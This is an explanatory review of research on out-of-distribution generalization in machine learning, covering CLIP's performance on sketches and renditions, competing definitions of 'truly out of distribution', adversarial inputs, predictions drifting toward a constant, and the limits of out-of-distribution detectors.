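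Aaronson and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the distribution of the features in A to change, as long as their weight ratio stays above a positive number r. But the ratio is zero when unseen combinations of features in A make up a share ε of the test inputs.

They illustrated the role of sparsity with United States census data. They trained models on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Texas. They varied the strength of a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero to control how many of the 711 columns a model used.

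| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last three models would have scored almost the same in a test within California, but in Texas the densest one did about nine points worse than the one with 102 columns. The models with more columns included columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. This supports the general idea but doesn't test the theorem directly. Aaronson and colleagues compared the columns one at a time, not jointly, and they don't know which features the true rule uses. They also dropped categories found only in Texas, so the test covers features that changed or disappeared, not new ones.

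The theorem is harder to apply to drawings, because a sketch changes nearly all of the pixels, whereas a yellow pixel changes only one input feature out of thousands. The theorem helps only if the input already includes something like "outline" as a feature whose distribution is the same in photographs and sketches. Aaronson and colleagues extend it to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, but those sums must also keep their distribution when the style changes. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real network computes such features.

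### Separating photographs from renditions

Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs were much less accurate on sketches and paintings than on photographs. CLIP did far better on the same tests, but its training pictures came from the web, which is full of sketches and paintings. These styles were therefore probably not new to it, although many researchers took its results as evidence that it could generalize to new styles.

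In an earlier study, from 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. That study dealt with *sample contamination*, in which training includes copies or near-copies of test pictures, but not with *domain contamination*, in which training includes other pictures in the same style. A training set with no copy of a particular sketch of a cat can still contain millions of other sketches.

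Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the style itself from the training data. They started with LAION-200M, a version of the LAION-400M web collection without near-duplicates, and labelled 19,000 of its pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine-grained texture counted as natural, even if blurry or filtered. Pictures with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Pictures with elements of both, or of neither, counted as ambiguous.

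The researchers then used these labels to build two classifiers, one for natural images and one for renditions. They set a strict threshold for each, so that 98% of the pictures it selected from a validation set were correct. As a result, the classifiers missed many suitable pictures, finding only 41% of the natural images in the validation set and 35% of the renditions. They left almost 64% of LAION-200M in neither group. The pictures they selected formed LAION-Natural, with about 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

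The same classifiers showed that the 2023 study had left at least 11 million renditions in its training set. They also found pictures of the wrong kind in the standard test sets. For example, 101 of a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 pictures from DomainNet-Painting were natural images. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues also made clean versions of the test sets.

### CLIP without renditions

They trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of about 57 million pictures each. The first was LAION-Natural. They made the second by replacing 13 million of its pictures with renditions, and the third by replacing 16 million. The fourth was a random sample of LAION-200M, which they estimate was 8% to 14% renditions. The table shows average accuracy on the clean tests.

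| Training pictures | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random set of images, but almost as accurate on natural images. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets as small as 4 million images. At every size, the natural-only model had about 0.4 times the other model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests. They expect the gap to persist with larger training sets, but 57 million images is still small for a web collection.

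They describe the apparent generalization of models trained on web data as an "illusion". That is a fair description of the original test results. A sketch of a cat has no features that are new to a model trained on the whole web, and may well be in-distribution. But the model trained only on natural images still got 17.8% of renditions right. The tests have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so guessing would get at most 0.5% right, and so some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings.

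A few uncontrolled differences could affect the size of the gap. The two collections probably contain different mixtures of objects, so removing renditions may also have removed some subjects. The strict classifier for natural images also makes mistakes, and 2% of 57 million pictures is more than a million. If some of these are renditions, even 17.8% may be slightly too high for a model that has never seen one.

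The comparison also can't show how much of the gap is due to texture. Renditions lack fine texture almost by definition, because the researchers used texture to separate the two groups, but they also differ from photographs in colour and composition. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that people had hoped larger datasets would stop networks from relying on texture. Their results suggest that adding more photographs is not enough.

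### Mixing the two kinds of picture

The separate collections also let Mayilvahanan and colleagues vary the share of renditions while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. Overall accuracy was best with a substantial share of both renditions and natural images, and the best range was similar for training sets of different sizes. However, they report this range inconsistently. They give the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the main text but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption, so only an equal mixture falls within both ranges.

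In another experiment, they added increasing numbers of renditions to a fixed number of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The model therefore learns something from natural images that helps it recognize renditions, such as what the objects look like, and a small number of renditions can supply the rest. Still, adding a few renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than adding a far larger number of natural images did.

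The benefit was smaller in the other direction. Adding renditions improved accuracy on natural images slightly at first, but further additions soon made little difference.

### Training on other styles

These experiments compare models that saw renditions with models that saw none, so they don't show whether training on some styles, such as paintings and clip art, helps with a style missing from the training data. Kempf and colleagues tested this by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images. They started each mixture with natural images of every class, then added pictures from DomainNet, which has the same classes in five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles.

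The researchers divided the classes into two groups and always tested on the same group, called the held-out classes here. For the sketch test, some models were trained without sketches and others were trained with sketches of the other group. The training sets were kept comparable in size.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
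| Sketches of the other group | 19.2% |
| Four other styles and sketches of the other group | 28.1% |
| All five styles, including sketches of the held-out classes | 44.3% |

Training on four other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although the training data contained no sketches. This closed about 43% of the gap between a model trained only on natural images and one trained on sketches of the held-out classes. Training on other styles raised accuracy on clip art to 27.4%, compared with 36.6% for a model trained on clip art of the held-out classes. The general pattern also held with other base datasets and network types. Some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy.

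One explanation is that extra styles make the medium vary in the training data. If cats appear in photographs, paintings and clip art, training encourages the model to rely more on what these pictures share, such as the outline, and less on fur. Wiles and colleagues set the same condition when they required the training data to include more than one value of a factor.

Adding sketches of the other group to the training data made performance on the held-out sketches slightly worse. One might expect the opposite, since the held-out sketches were no longer a new style but a novel combination of familiar style and familiar class. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows something from one group of classes, a model can learn that sketches always belong to that group. In the earlier toy classifier, the weight on pencil strokes stayed at a random value because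 it got no training signal. Here, training pushes that weight toward the wrong classes.

To test this, they replaced those sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The last figure closes about 70% of the gap. Sketches can therefore help with unseen sketches, provided that they don't also teach the model to expect the wrong answers. (The replacement sketches came from a different collection, so their variety may account for some of the improvement.)

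The doodles were an exception. Even with all the other styles in training, a model recognized only 1.7% of doodles from the held-out classes, compared with 50.7% from classes it had seen as doodles. Some captions named the style, and the researchers first thought this might have led the model to treat doodles separately. When they removed the style from every caption, the model's final features for doodles moved closer to its features for other pictures, but accuracy on doodles from the held-out classes fell to 0.7%.

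Kempf and colleagues then identified the neurons that contributed most to the model's answer for each class and style, and traced the connections between them. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles, and their connections were less similar. The model may have learned a separate way of recognizing doodles, which works for the doodle classes in its training data but can't use what the model learned about other objects from photographs. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is only correlational, as the researchers did not change the internal steps to see whether accuracy improved.

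### Pretrained models and styles made to be new

Developers often train a pretrained model further on a few styles, hoping it will work on another. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the resulting accuracy comes from pretraining. They took test pictures from five collections and measured each one's *alignment*, their term for how closely a picture matches its correct label in CLIP's features before any further training.

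Alignment predicted accuracy well. After further training, accuracy was close to perfect for pictures with high alignment and could be almost zero for those with low alignment. The further training mostly failed to help with pictures that the original model handled badly, and recent methods did no better on them than a combination of older ones. A low alignment score may sometimes reflect a wrong label or an unclear picture, so style may not explain all of these failures.

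Teterwak and colleagues also looked up the most similar picture in LAION-400M for each test picture. The similarity between the two pictures predicted accuracy only weakly. Domain contamination gives a model the opportunity to learn a style, but the model may still not learn to connect that style with the right labels.

Natural styles that are absent from web training data are now hard to find. ImageNet-C, a standard test that adds effects such as blur and noise to photographs, has the same problem as the sketches, because the web contains many blurry and noisy pictures. Li and colleagues therefore made their distortions very artificial. They applied six distortions, at five strengths, to pictures from 16 broad classes, and tested 58 vision models as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also showed 19 people distorted pictures for up to 2.5 seconds each.

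Most models did much worse than they did on ImageNet-C, and their scores varied widely, but the best ones matched or beat the best human participants. These results suggest that some models can cope with features that are at least very unusual in their training data, so "illusion" is too strong a description of web-trained models in general. The tested models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

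It is less certain how new the distortions are. Li and colleagues chose them to be rare on the web, but a rare feature can still lie inside the support of the training distribution. In CLIP's feature space, the new pictures were at a distance of about 70 from LAION, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. They were also harder for models to recognize, but this is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can make a picture harder by destroying information. The researchers tuned the strongest versions until either people or a standard model did no better than chance. If so little of the object remains that nobody can recognize it, a wrong answer is not evidence about whether the model could have handled an unfamiliar style.

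## What counts as truly out of distribution

Researchers broadly agree that training gives a model no basis for answering some inputs, but they draw the boundary in at least five ways. An input could count as truly out of distribution because:

- it comes from a distribution that differs from the training distribution,
- it had zero probability in training,
- it belongs to a class that was absent from training,
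- it shares no features with the training data that bear on the answer, or
- the task has no right answer for it.

Five inputs to the cat-or-dog classifier, again trained only on photographs, show the differences. One is a photograph of a cat in which a single pixel has a colour that never occurred at that position in training. The others are a bicycle, a crude line drawing of a cat, random noise, and a photograph of a cat with a tiny *adversarial* change, designed to make the classifier answer "dog".

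| Input | Different distribution | Zero probability | New class | No relevant shared features | No right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat, one odd pixel** | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| **Bicycle** | yes | yes | yes | usually | yes |
| **Line drawing of a cat** | yes | yes | no | depends on the model | no |
| **Random noise** | yes | yes | yes, loosely | yes | yes |
| **Adversarial cat** | yes | depends on the camera | no | no | no |

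The two broadest definitions count the image with the odd pixel as out of distribution, even though that pixel shouldn't affect the output of any reasonable classifier. The other three exclude that image, but they also exclude the adversarial image, which the classifier gets wrong.

### Different distributions and zero probability

*Explanation Shift* (2023) defines a new dataset as out of distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the same condition, then distinguishes cases by whether the link between inputs and labels has stayed the same. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the term just as broadly, to include any generalization problem that is not in-distribution. For example, translating new UN documents is in-distribution for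 a system trained on UN documents, but a tool whose users' preferences change over time has an out-of-distribution problem.

This definition can classify a collection of inputs but not a single input. Pictures of cats indoors make up 40% of the training distribution, so a collection of only those pictures is out of distribution, even though each picture is entirely ordinary for this classifier. In their survey of out-of-distribution detection, Yang and colleagues let the application determine which distribution is meant, which amounts to admitting that the definition is incomplete until an application is specified.

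Zero training probability does apply to single inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines the out-of-distribution inputs as everything outside the set of in-distribution ones. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a similar rule for image generators: a picture is out of distribution if no training example had its combination of concepts. The paper then separates two cases. In the "compositional" case, each concept occurred in training in the same position. In the "positional" case, training had the same concepts in a different order. If every training picture has a red object on the left and a blue one on the right, a picture with the colours swapped is positional, because blue never occurred on the left. (Whether that makes it a novel combination or a new feature depends, once more, on whether colour and place are separate factors.)

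There may be no inputs with a probability of exactly zero. Cameras add random noise to every brightness value, and this noise is usually modeled with a normal distribution, which gives every value some probability. Say the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, and one pixel differs from its normal value by 20% of that range. That is 20 standard deviations, where the density is about 10⁻⁸⁷ of its peak. Nobody will ever see this happen by chance, but the probability isn't zero. Taken literally, the definition therefore puts every possible picture, including pure static, inside the support.

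*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues against replacing zero with a low density threshold, even when the true density is known exactly. An invertible change of representation keeps all the information in a picture, so it shouldn't change whether the picture is an outlier. But it does change densities, as in the earlier brightness example, so the same picture can fall on either side of the threshold. An impossible picture, however, stays impossible under any such change.

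### New classes, relevant features and right answers

Most work on detection counts an input as out of distribution if its class was absent from training. This definition puts the bicycle out of distribution and the line drawing in distribution, as most people would want. But the classifier may not help identify out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane. It learned features that separate cats from dogs, and training did not require features that separate animals from vehicles.

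The boundary also depends on the labels. A photograph of a Siamese cat is an ordinary input if the labels are "cat" and "dog", but it belongs to a new class if the labels are breeds and training had no Siamese. A wolf is a harder case, and I doubt more careful wording would settle whether it is a new class or an unusual dog. Random noise belongs to no class, so it counts as truly out of distribution only if "nothing" is treated as a class.

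Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, come closer to a definition by features. They reserve the term for outliers that share no "semantic content" with the training distribution and lie beyond any shift that developers could reasonably foresee. Their example is a character whose label is not among the training labels, given to a model that reads handwritten English. But a character with a new label can still share many features with English letters, such as strokes and curves.

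Someone also has to decide which features are relevant, and whether that means relevant to the true answer or to the model's answer. For a classifier that relies only on fur, the line drawing is inside the boundary in the first sense and outside it in the second.

Asking whether the task has a right answer avoids that choice and clearly classifies all five inputs, but this criterion fails on other cases. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model learns codes for operations on letters, such as one for "replace each letter with the one 13 places later" and another for "move the first letter to the end". The paper calls a test out of distribution if training included none of its operations, and "partially" so if training included some of them. A code that is new to the model has a right answer, because its designers gave it a meaning, but the model may have no way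 to work out that meaning from its training.

All of the narrower definitions exclude the phrase "not bad" from the earlier review example. Both words and both labels occurred in training, and the phrase has a right answer, but training did not determine which of two rules was right. If "truly out of distribution" means that training gives no basis for the answer, "not bad" arguably qualifies, even though it looks like an ordinary novel combination.

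### Adversarial changes

An adversarial change works by adding up many tiny effects. For example, a classifier might compute its score as a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". A photograph of a cat scores 2. An attacker changes every value by 1% of the brightness range, up where the weight is negative and down where it is positive. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, and together they lower it by about 3.07, to −1.07. The classifier then labels the picture "dog", although it looks the same to a person. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.06.

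Is the altered picture outside the training distribution? With the camera noise described above, it isn't. The density of a noise pattern depends only on its total squared size, and the attacker's pattern is as large as ordinary noise. The altered photograph is then about as probable as any other photograph of the same scene, while the one with the odd pixel is vastly less probable. Ranking inputs by probability gets these two backwards. (Real attacks may use larger changes, and real noise is messier than this, so the calculation shows only that an adversarial picture *can* lie inside the support.)

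Papers differ on how to classify adversarial inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists adversarial changes as an example of covariate shift, along with changes of background and sensor. Mohseni and colleagues treat adversarial error as separate from the errors that distribution shift causes, and note that the altered input keeps its meaning.

I think it is better to treat this case separately, because training provides more than enough information to get the right answer. The picture has the cat's ears, fur and outline, and a different model trained on the same photographs might label it correctly, so the error comes from the rule this classifier learned.

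*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes dropping the question and looking for inputs that are "out of model scope", meaning those the model gets wrong. This includes the adversarial cat and excludes the image with the odd pixel if the model classifies it correctly. It also includes any dark photograph the model misclassifies, however common such photographs were in training. The proposal describes what a safety monitor should catch rather than how an input relates to the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, find the same tension between detecting new classes and detecting failures, and call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined".

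### Farquhar and Gal's types

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the standard definition of out-of-distribution data as data from a different distribution than the training data. They worry that the term's ambiguity may lead researchers to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when their results hold only in limited cases. For example, a classifier's success on blurred photographs, which come from a different distribution, is not evidence of how it would handle a new kind of object, such as a bicycle.

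They separate four types of data instead: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They also offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of research covers. Going by the plain meaning of the names, the types might line up with the four classes of input like this:

| Type | Example for the cat-or-dog classifier | Class of input |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformed** | photographs with added blur | usually a new feature |
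| **Related** | cats and dogs photographed in another country | any of the first three classes |
| **Complement** | pictures of anything except cats and dogs | often truly out of distribution |
| **Synthetic** | computer-generated scenes, or random noise | any of the four |

These types match the classes only loosely because the types describe where a dataset comes from, while the classes describe what a single input contains. For example, cutting a dog out of a photograph taken on grass and pasting it onto a carpet is a transformation, but the result is a novel combination. Researchers can report the source of their data more easily than what each input contains, but the source doesn't show whether training gave the model a basis for any particular answer.

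### Riché's regimes

A forum post by Riché, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, sorts inputs by how a model might respond to them. It is speculation, as the title says, and reports no experiments of its own. Four of its regimes apply to models in general:

- With *no extractable information*, the model falls back on some baseline behaviour.
- With *extreme information*, a feature has a value beyond its training range, and the model may go on behaving as it did at the edge of that range.
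- In the *inner* regime, every feature value is familiar but the mix is new, and the model may blend the behaviours it learned for the closest familiar inputs.
- *Disrupting* inputs break whichever of these habits the model has. An adversarial search can find them, and so can moving extremely far from the training data.

(A fifth regime concerns language models that revert from their fine-tuning to habits from pretraining.)

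Inner inputs correspond to novel combinations, and extreme inputs to new values of a known factor. The evidence for the proposed responses is mixed. Schott and colleagues' results on values outside the training range roughly fit the prediction that outputs stay near the edge of that range. The CoinRun agent fits the prediction of blending less well, because it followed only one of two possible rules. The claim about missing information has the most research behind it.

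### Drifting to a constant

Many researchers expect neural networks to give erratic and overconfident answers on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a single constant, close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. Kang and colleagues call this guess the *optimal constant solution*:

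f* = the constant f that minimizes (1/N) · [ℓ(f, y₁) + … + ℓ(f, y_N)],

where y₁, …, y_N are the training answers and ℓ is the loss. With the usual loss for classification, f* is the frequency of each class in training. The cat-or-dog photographs are 60% cats, so the classifier would drift towards "cat, with 60% probability". With squared error, f* is the average answer, towards which Schott and colleagues' predictions also leaned.

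Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three kinds of loss. The tests included ImageNet networks on sketches and other renditions, skin images from patients in other countries, faces with added blur, and product reviews by new users. To score how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set and took the average probability that the classifier gave to the correct source. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and types of network.

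Some of the networks predicted both a number and a standard deviation, and for these the optimal constant has a large standard deviation. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted standard deviation grew towards that value, so shrinking outputs alone don't explain the networks' behaviour.

A layer multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds constants called biases. According to Kang and colleagues, training tunes the weights to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie, so features in other directions contribute less to the layer's output. For example, if a layer responds to just one direction, features of length 3 in that direction contribute 3 to its output, but features of the same length at an angle of 80 degrees contribute only 0.52. Over several layers, they argue, the signal from the input fades, and the biases determine what is left. In the MNIST and CIFAR10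 networks they examined, the signal did shrink in the later layers as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. When they removed the signal altogether, the output produced by the biases alone was close to f*.

They also prove that such fading happens easily in a simplified kind of deep network if the unfamiliar features lie outside a very narrow set of directions, but it is a hypothesis that the features do lie outside it. The theory also only partly explains the value of the constant. In the simplified network, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches f* only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

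Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits adversarially, the network's predictions moved further from the constant than on ordinary digits. The altered digits also produced larger internal signals in every layer, perhaps because the attack aligns features with the weights. The second exception was a network that estimates age from faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled "impulse" noise moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The pencil hatching in the earlier example misled the classifier in the same way.

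I would also be careful about applying the result to truly out-of-distribution inputs. The study covers only covariate shift, so its test inputs had right answers, and many of them were new styles. For the product reviews, the researchers kept only test examples the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could bring predictions closer to the constant. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the score. A test set made up of one familiar kind of input scores high because it is easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network handles it well.

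### Confidence far from the data

An older result seems to contradict this one. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, review a proof by Hein and colleagues that a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function, Wx + b, within each. The outermost regions extend forever, so an input x multiplied by a growing number α eventually stays in one of them. The score there is αWx + b, which grows without limit unless Wx is zero.

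Both results can hold because they concern inputs that are far from the training data in different ways. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 0.4 + 0.2α, where α is the factor by which the input is scaled. At α = 1 the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 65%, and at α = 50 it gives 99.997%. But brightness values have a maximum, so nobody can make a photograph 50 times brighter in the same file format. The inputs in Kang and colleagues' tests were unusual more in direction than in length, and their theory assumes that length is limited. When the direction is unfamiliar enough, Wx is close to zero and only b remains. Confidence can grow further with measurements that have no fixed maximum, such as prices or distances.

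A model whose predictions drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs isn't automatically safe. An ordinary cat-or-dog classifier that has settled at 60% cat still outputs "cat" every time. Kang and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with networks that predict the reward for each possible action. A right label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that predicts the average reward for each action will abstain, since 0 is higher. On four datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, while the ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

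A later study with the same first author, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), tested a version of the claim by fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. This split matches the answers to the unfamiliar training questions, not the average over all the training questions.

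In a second test, the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that answer to new questions that were unfamiliar. This pattern disappeared when they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity. Developers can therefore choose a pretrained model's default answer to some extent. But the researchers measured unfamiliarity by how badly the original model did on a question, so the study is more about gaps in a model's knowledge than about strange inputs.

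### Relative to what?

Under all of these definitions, whether an input is out of distribution depends on the task as well as the training set. A photo of a bicycle on a lawn has no right answer for a cat-or-dog classifier, but it is an easy case for a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes.

The best evidence that the representation matters comes from materials science. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) tested models on groups of materials kept out of training, such as all those containing magnesium or all those containing oxygen. Judged by its elements, each test material had a new feature, yet most of these tests were not challenging. The paper therefore distinguishes "statistically" out-of-distribution test sets, in which some attribute is distributed differently, from "representationally" out-of-distribution ones, which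 lie outside the region the training data occupies in the model's learned feature space. Even within a single test set, an estimate of density in that space could separate well-predicted materials from poorly predicted ones.

Calling an input out of distribution relative to a representation explains nothing if people can choose the representation after seeing the results, because they can then label every failure out of distribution and every success in-distribution. The representation has to be fixed before the test. A model's learned features are an awkward choice, because the model may have learned to discard what makes an input unusual.

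Random noise is also a partial exception to the relative view. If a computer generated the noise without reference to any animal, the noise contains no information about one. Transforming the noise can't add any, so no training set or representation would help a model identify an animal in it. The task still matters, since the question "What is the average brightness?" has an answer.

Rocha and colleagues argue that whether training data determine an answer depends on which rules the learner considers. Their example is a "radial chirp", a ripple pattern whose spacing changes with distance from the centre. An exact model that recovered the underlying rule could identify the 56.3% of distant test points whose answers the training data determine. On those same points, groups of neural networks were confident and wrong, and measures based on distance from the training data gave the highest uncertainty.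 This is a single artificial example with a neat rule to find, but it shows that training data can determine the answer even for inputs far from them.

This suggests an exact definition of "no basis for a right answer." Let H be the set of rules that the learner's assumptions allow, and keep those that give the right answer on every input in the training support. If the remaining rules all agree on a new input, training determines the answer. If they disagree, or if the task has no right answer for that input, the input is truly out of distribution *relative to H*.

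When H contains every possible rule, the remaining rules disagree about everything outside the support, so the definition reduces to having zero probability. When H contains only rules that ignore the corner pixel, an odd value there doesn't make an input truly out of distribution. If H contains only additive rules, three cells of a two-by-two table determine the fourth. "Not bad" is truly out of distribution if H includes both "exactly one of the two words" and "at least one of them", but not if some assumption excludes one of those rules. The adversarial cat is usually not truly out of distribution, because the sensible rules all classify it as a cat and the classifier has learned a different rule.

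How well the definition works depends on H. For an additive learner, it treats the answer for "not bad" as settled, even though that answer is wrong. For most trained networks, nobody can write down which rules the training process would have considered, and outsiders often don't know the training distribution either.

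## Whether detectors can tell the classes apart

Nobody can list the rules a trained network might have learned, so developers who want a warning about strange inputs rely on detectors. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags those that score below a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random ordinary input gets a higher score than a random input the detector should flag. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

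### Three ways to score an input

*Confidence* detectors use the classifier's own output. The cat-or-dog classifier computes a number for each label, called a logit, and turns the logits a and b into probabilities with the softmax function, p(cat) = e^a / (e^a + e^b). The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the highest probability as its score. Logits of 10 and 8 give "cat" a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 2 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Other detectors' scores also depend on the logits' size. Max-logit uses the largest logit, here 10 or 2, and the energy score uses log(e^a + e^b), here about 10.1 or 2.1.

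*Distance* detectors compare the input's learned features with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis detector calculates the average features μ_c of each class c, and scores an input with features z as

s = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where Σ describes how much the features vary within a class. A difference of 0.3 therefore counts for a lot in a feature that rarely moves by more than 0.1, and for almost nothing in one that often moves by 2. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest training example, or to the tenth or hundredth closest.

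*Density* detectors fit a separate generative model to the training inputs and score each input by the model's estimate of its density, p(x). For text, the generative model is a language model, and the score depends on how predictable each word is from the words before it.

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative image models can give unfamiliar pictures a higher density than familiar ones, even though density looks like the most direct measure of the three. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes such errors to low-level statistics, and a simplified example shows how contrast, one such statistic, could cause them. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture varies independently around mid-grey, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Halving a typical picture's contrast then raises its log density by 1,152, which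 makes its density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher. Yet pictures drawn from this distribution almost never have such low contrast, because there are vastly more ways for the 3,072 values to vary by the usual amount than for all of them to stay close to grey.

*Typicality* tests are meant to correct for this by also flagging inputs with unusually high density. Li and colleagues point out that typicality has several definitions, which can lead to very different decisions, and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

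### The four inputs again

The table shows what each kind of score would probably do with the four inputs from the running example. These are predictions based on how the scores work, not measurements.

| Input | Confidence | Distance | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat indoors** | pass | pass | pass |
| **Dog indoors** | pass, unless the animal and the background favour different labels | depends on which features the classifier kept | may pass, because every part is familiar |
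| **Pencil sketch of a cat** | depends on how well the classifier reads outlines | flag, if the features include texture | may pass, because blank paper is easy to predict |
| **Radar noise** | flag, if the output drifts towards 60% cat | probably flag | probably flag |

The indoor dog is the hardest case. A classifier that uses only the animal's features labels it correctly with high confidence, while one that has learned to predict "cat" from an indoor background confidently mislabels it. Both can give the dog the same confidence and the same distance from the nearest group. A perfect density model would flag the dog because its density under the training distribution is zero. A real one may have learned mostly how neighbouring pixels go together, and a dog on a carpet is not unusual at that scale.

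### The case against detectors

According to Li and colleagues, a distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. They argue that neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and that no minor change to the scores would fix this.

The paper's first argument against distance scores is that a classifier may never learn the features that would reveal a new class. A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart was 95% accurate. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

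Li and colleagues tested how much a better distance score could help by training a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet pictures and pictures of new classes. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder tests. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary. Still, an ordinary detector has a harder task, since it has to find the boundary without any examples of the new classes.

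A distance score can also fail when the network has learned the features that distinguish a new class, because variation in the other features can hide the difference. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class differs from the known ones by 3 in a single feature. That feature alone would separate most of the new inputs from familiar ones. But the squared distance over all 100 features averages 100 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the new class raises that average by only 9.

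Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector on four ImageNet networks, keeping only the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for a given set of new pictures. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made the detector worse on other sets, so developers can't choose them without knowing what kind of input will arrive.

They argue that confidence scores are unreliable because a network can give low confidence to a familiar input that is ambiguous and high confidence to a strange one that looks clear. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which lowers a network's confidence in any one of them. When these photographs were the familiar inputs, confidence scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores also did no better than chance at flagging unfamiliar pictures of striped textures.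 Across 14 networks and several test sets, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pictures also passed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

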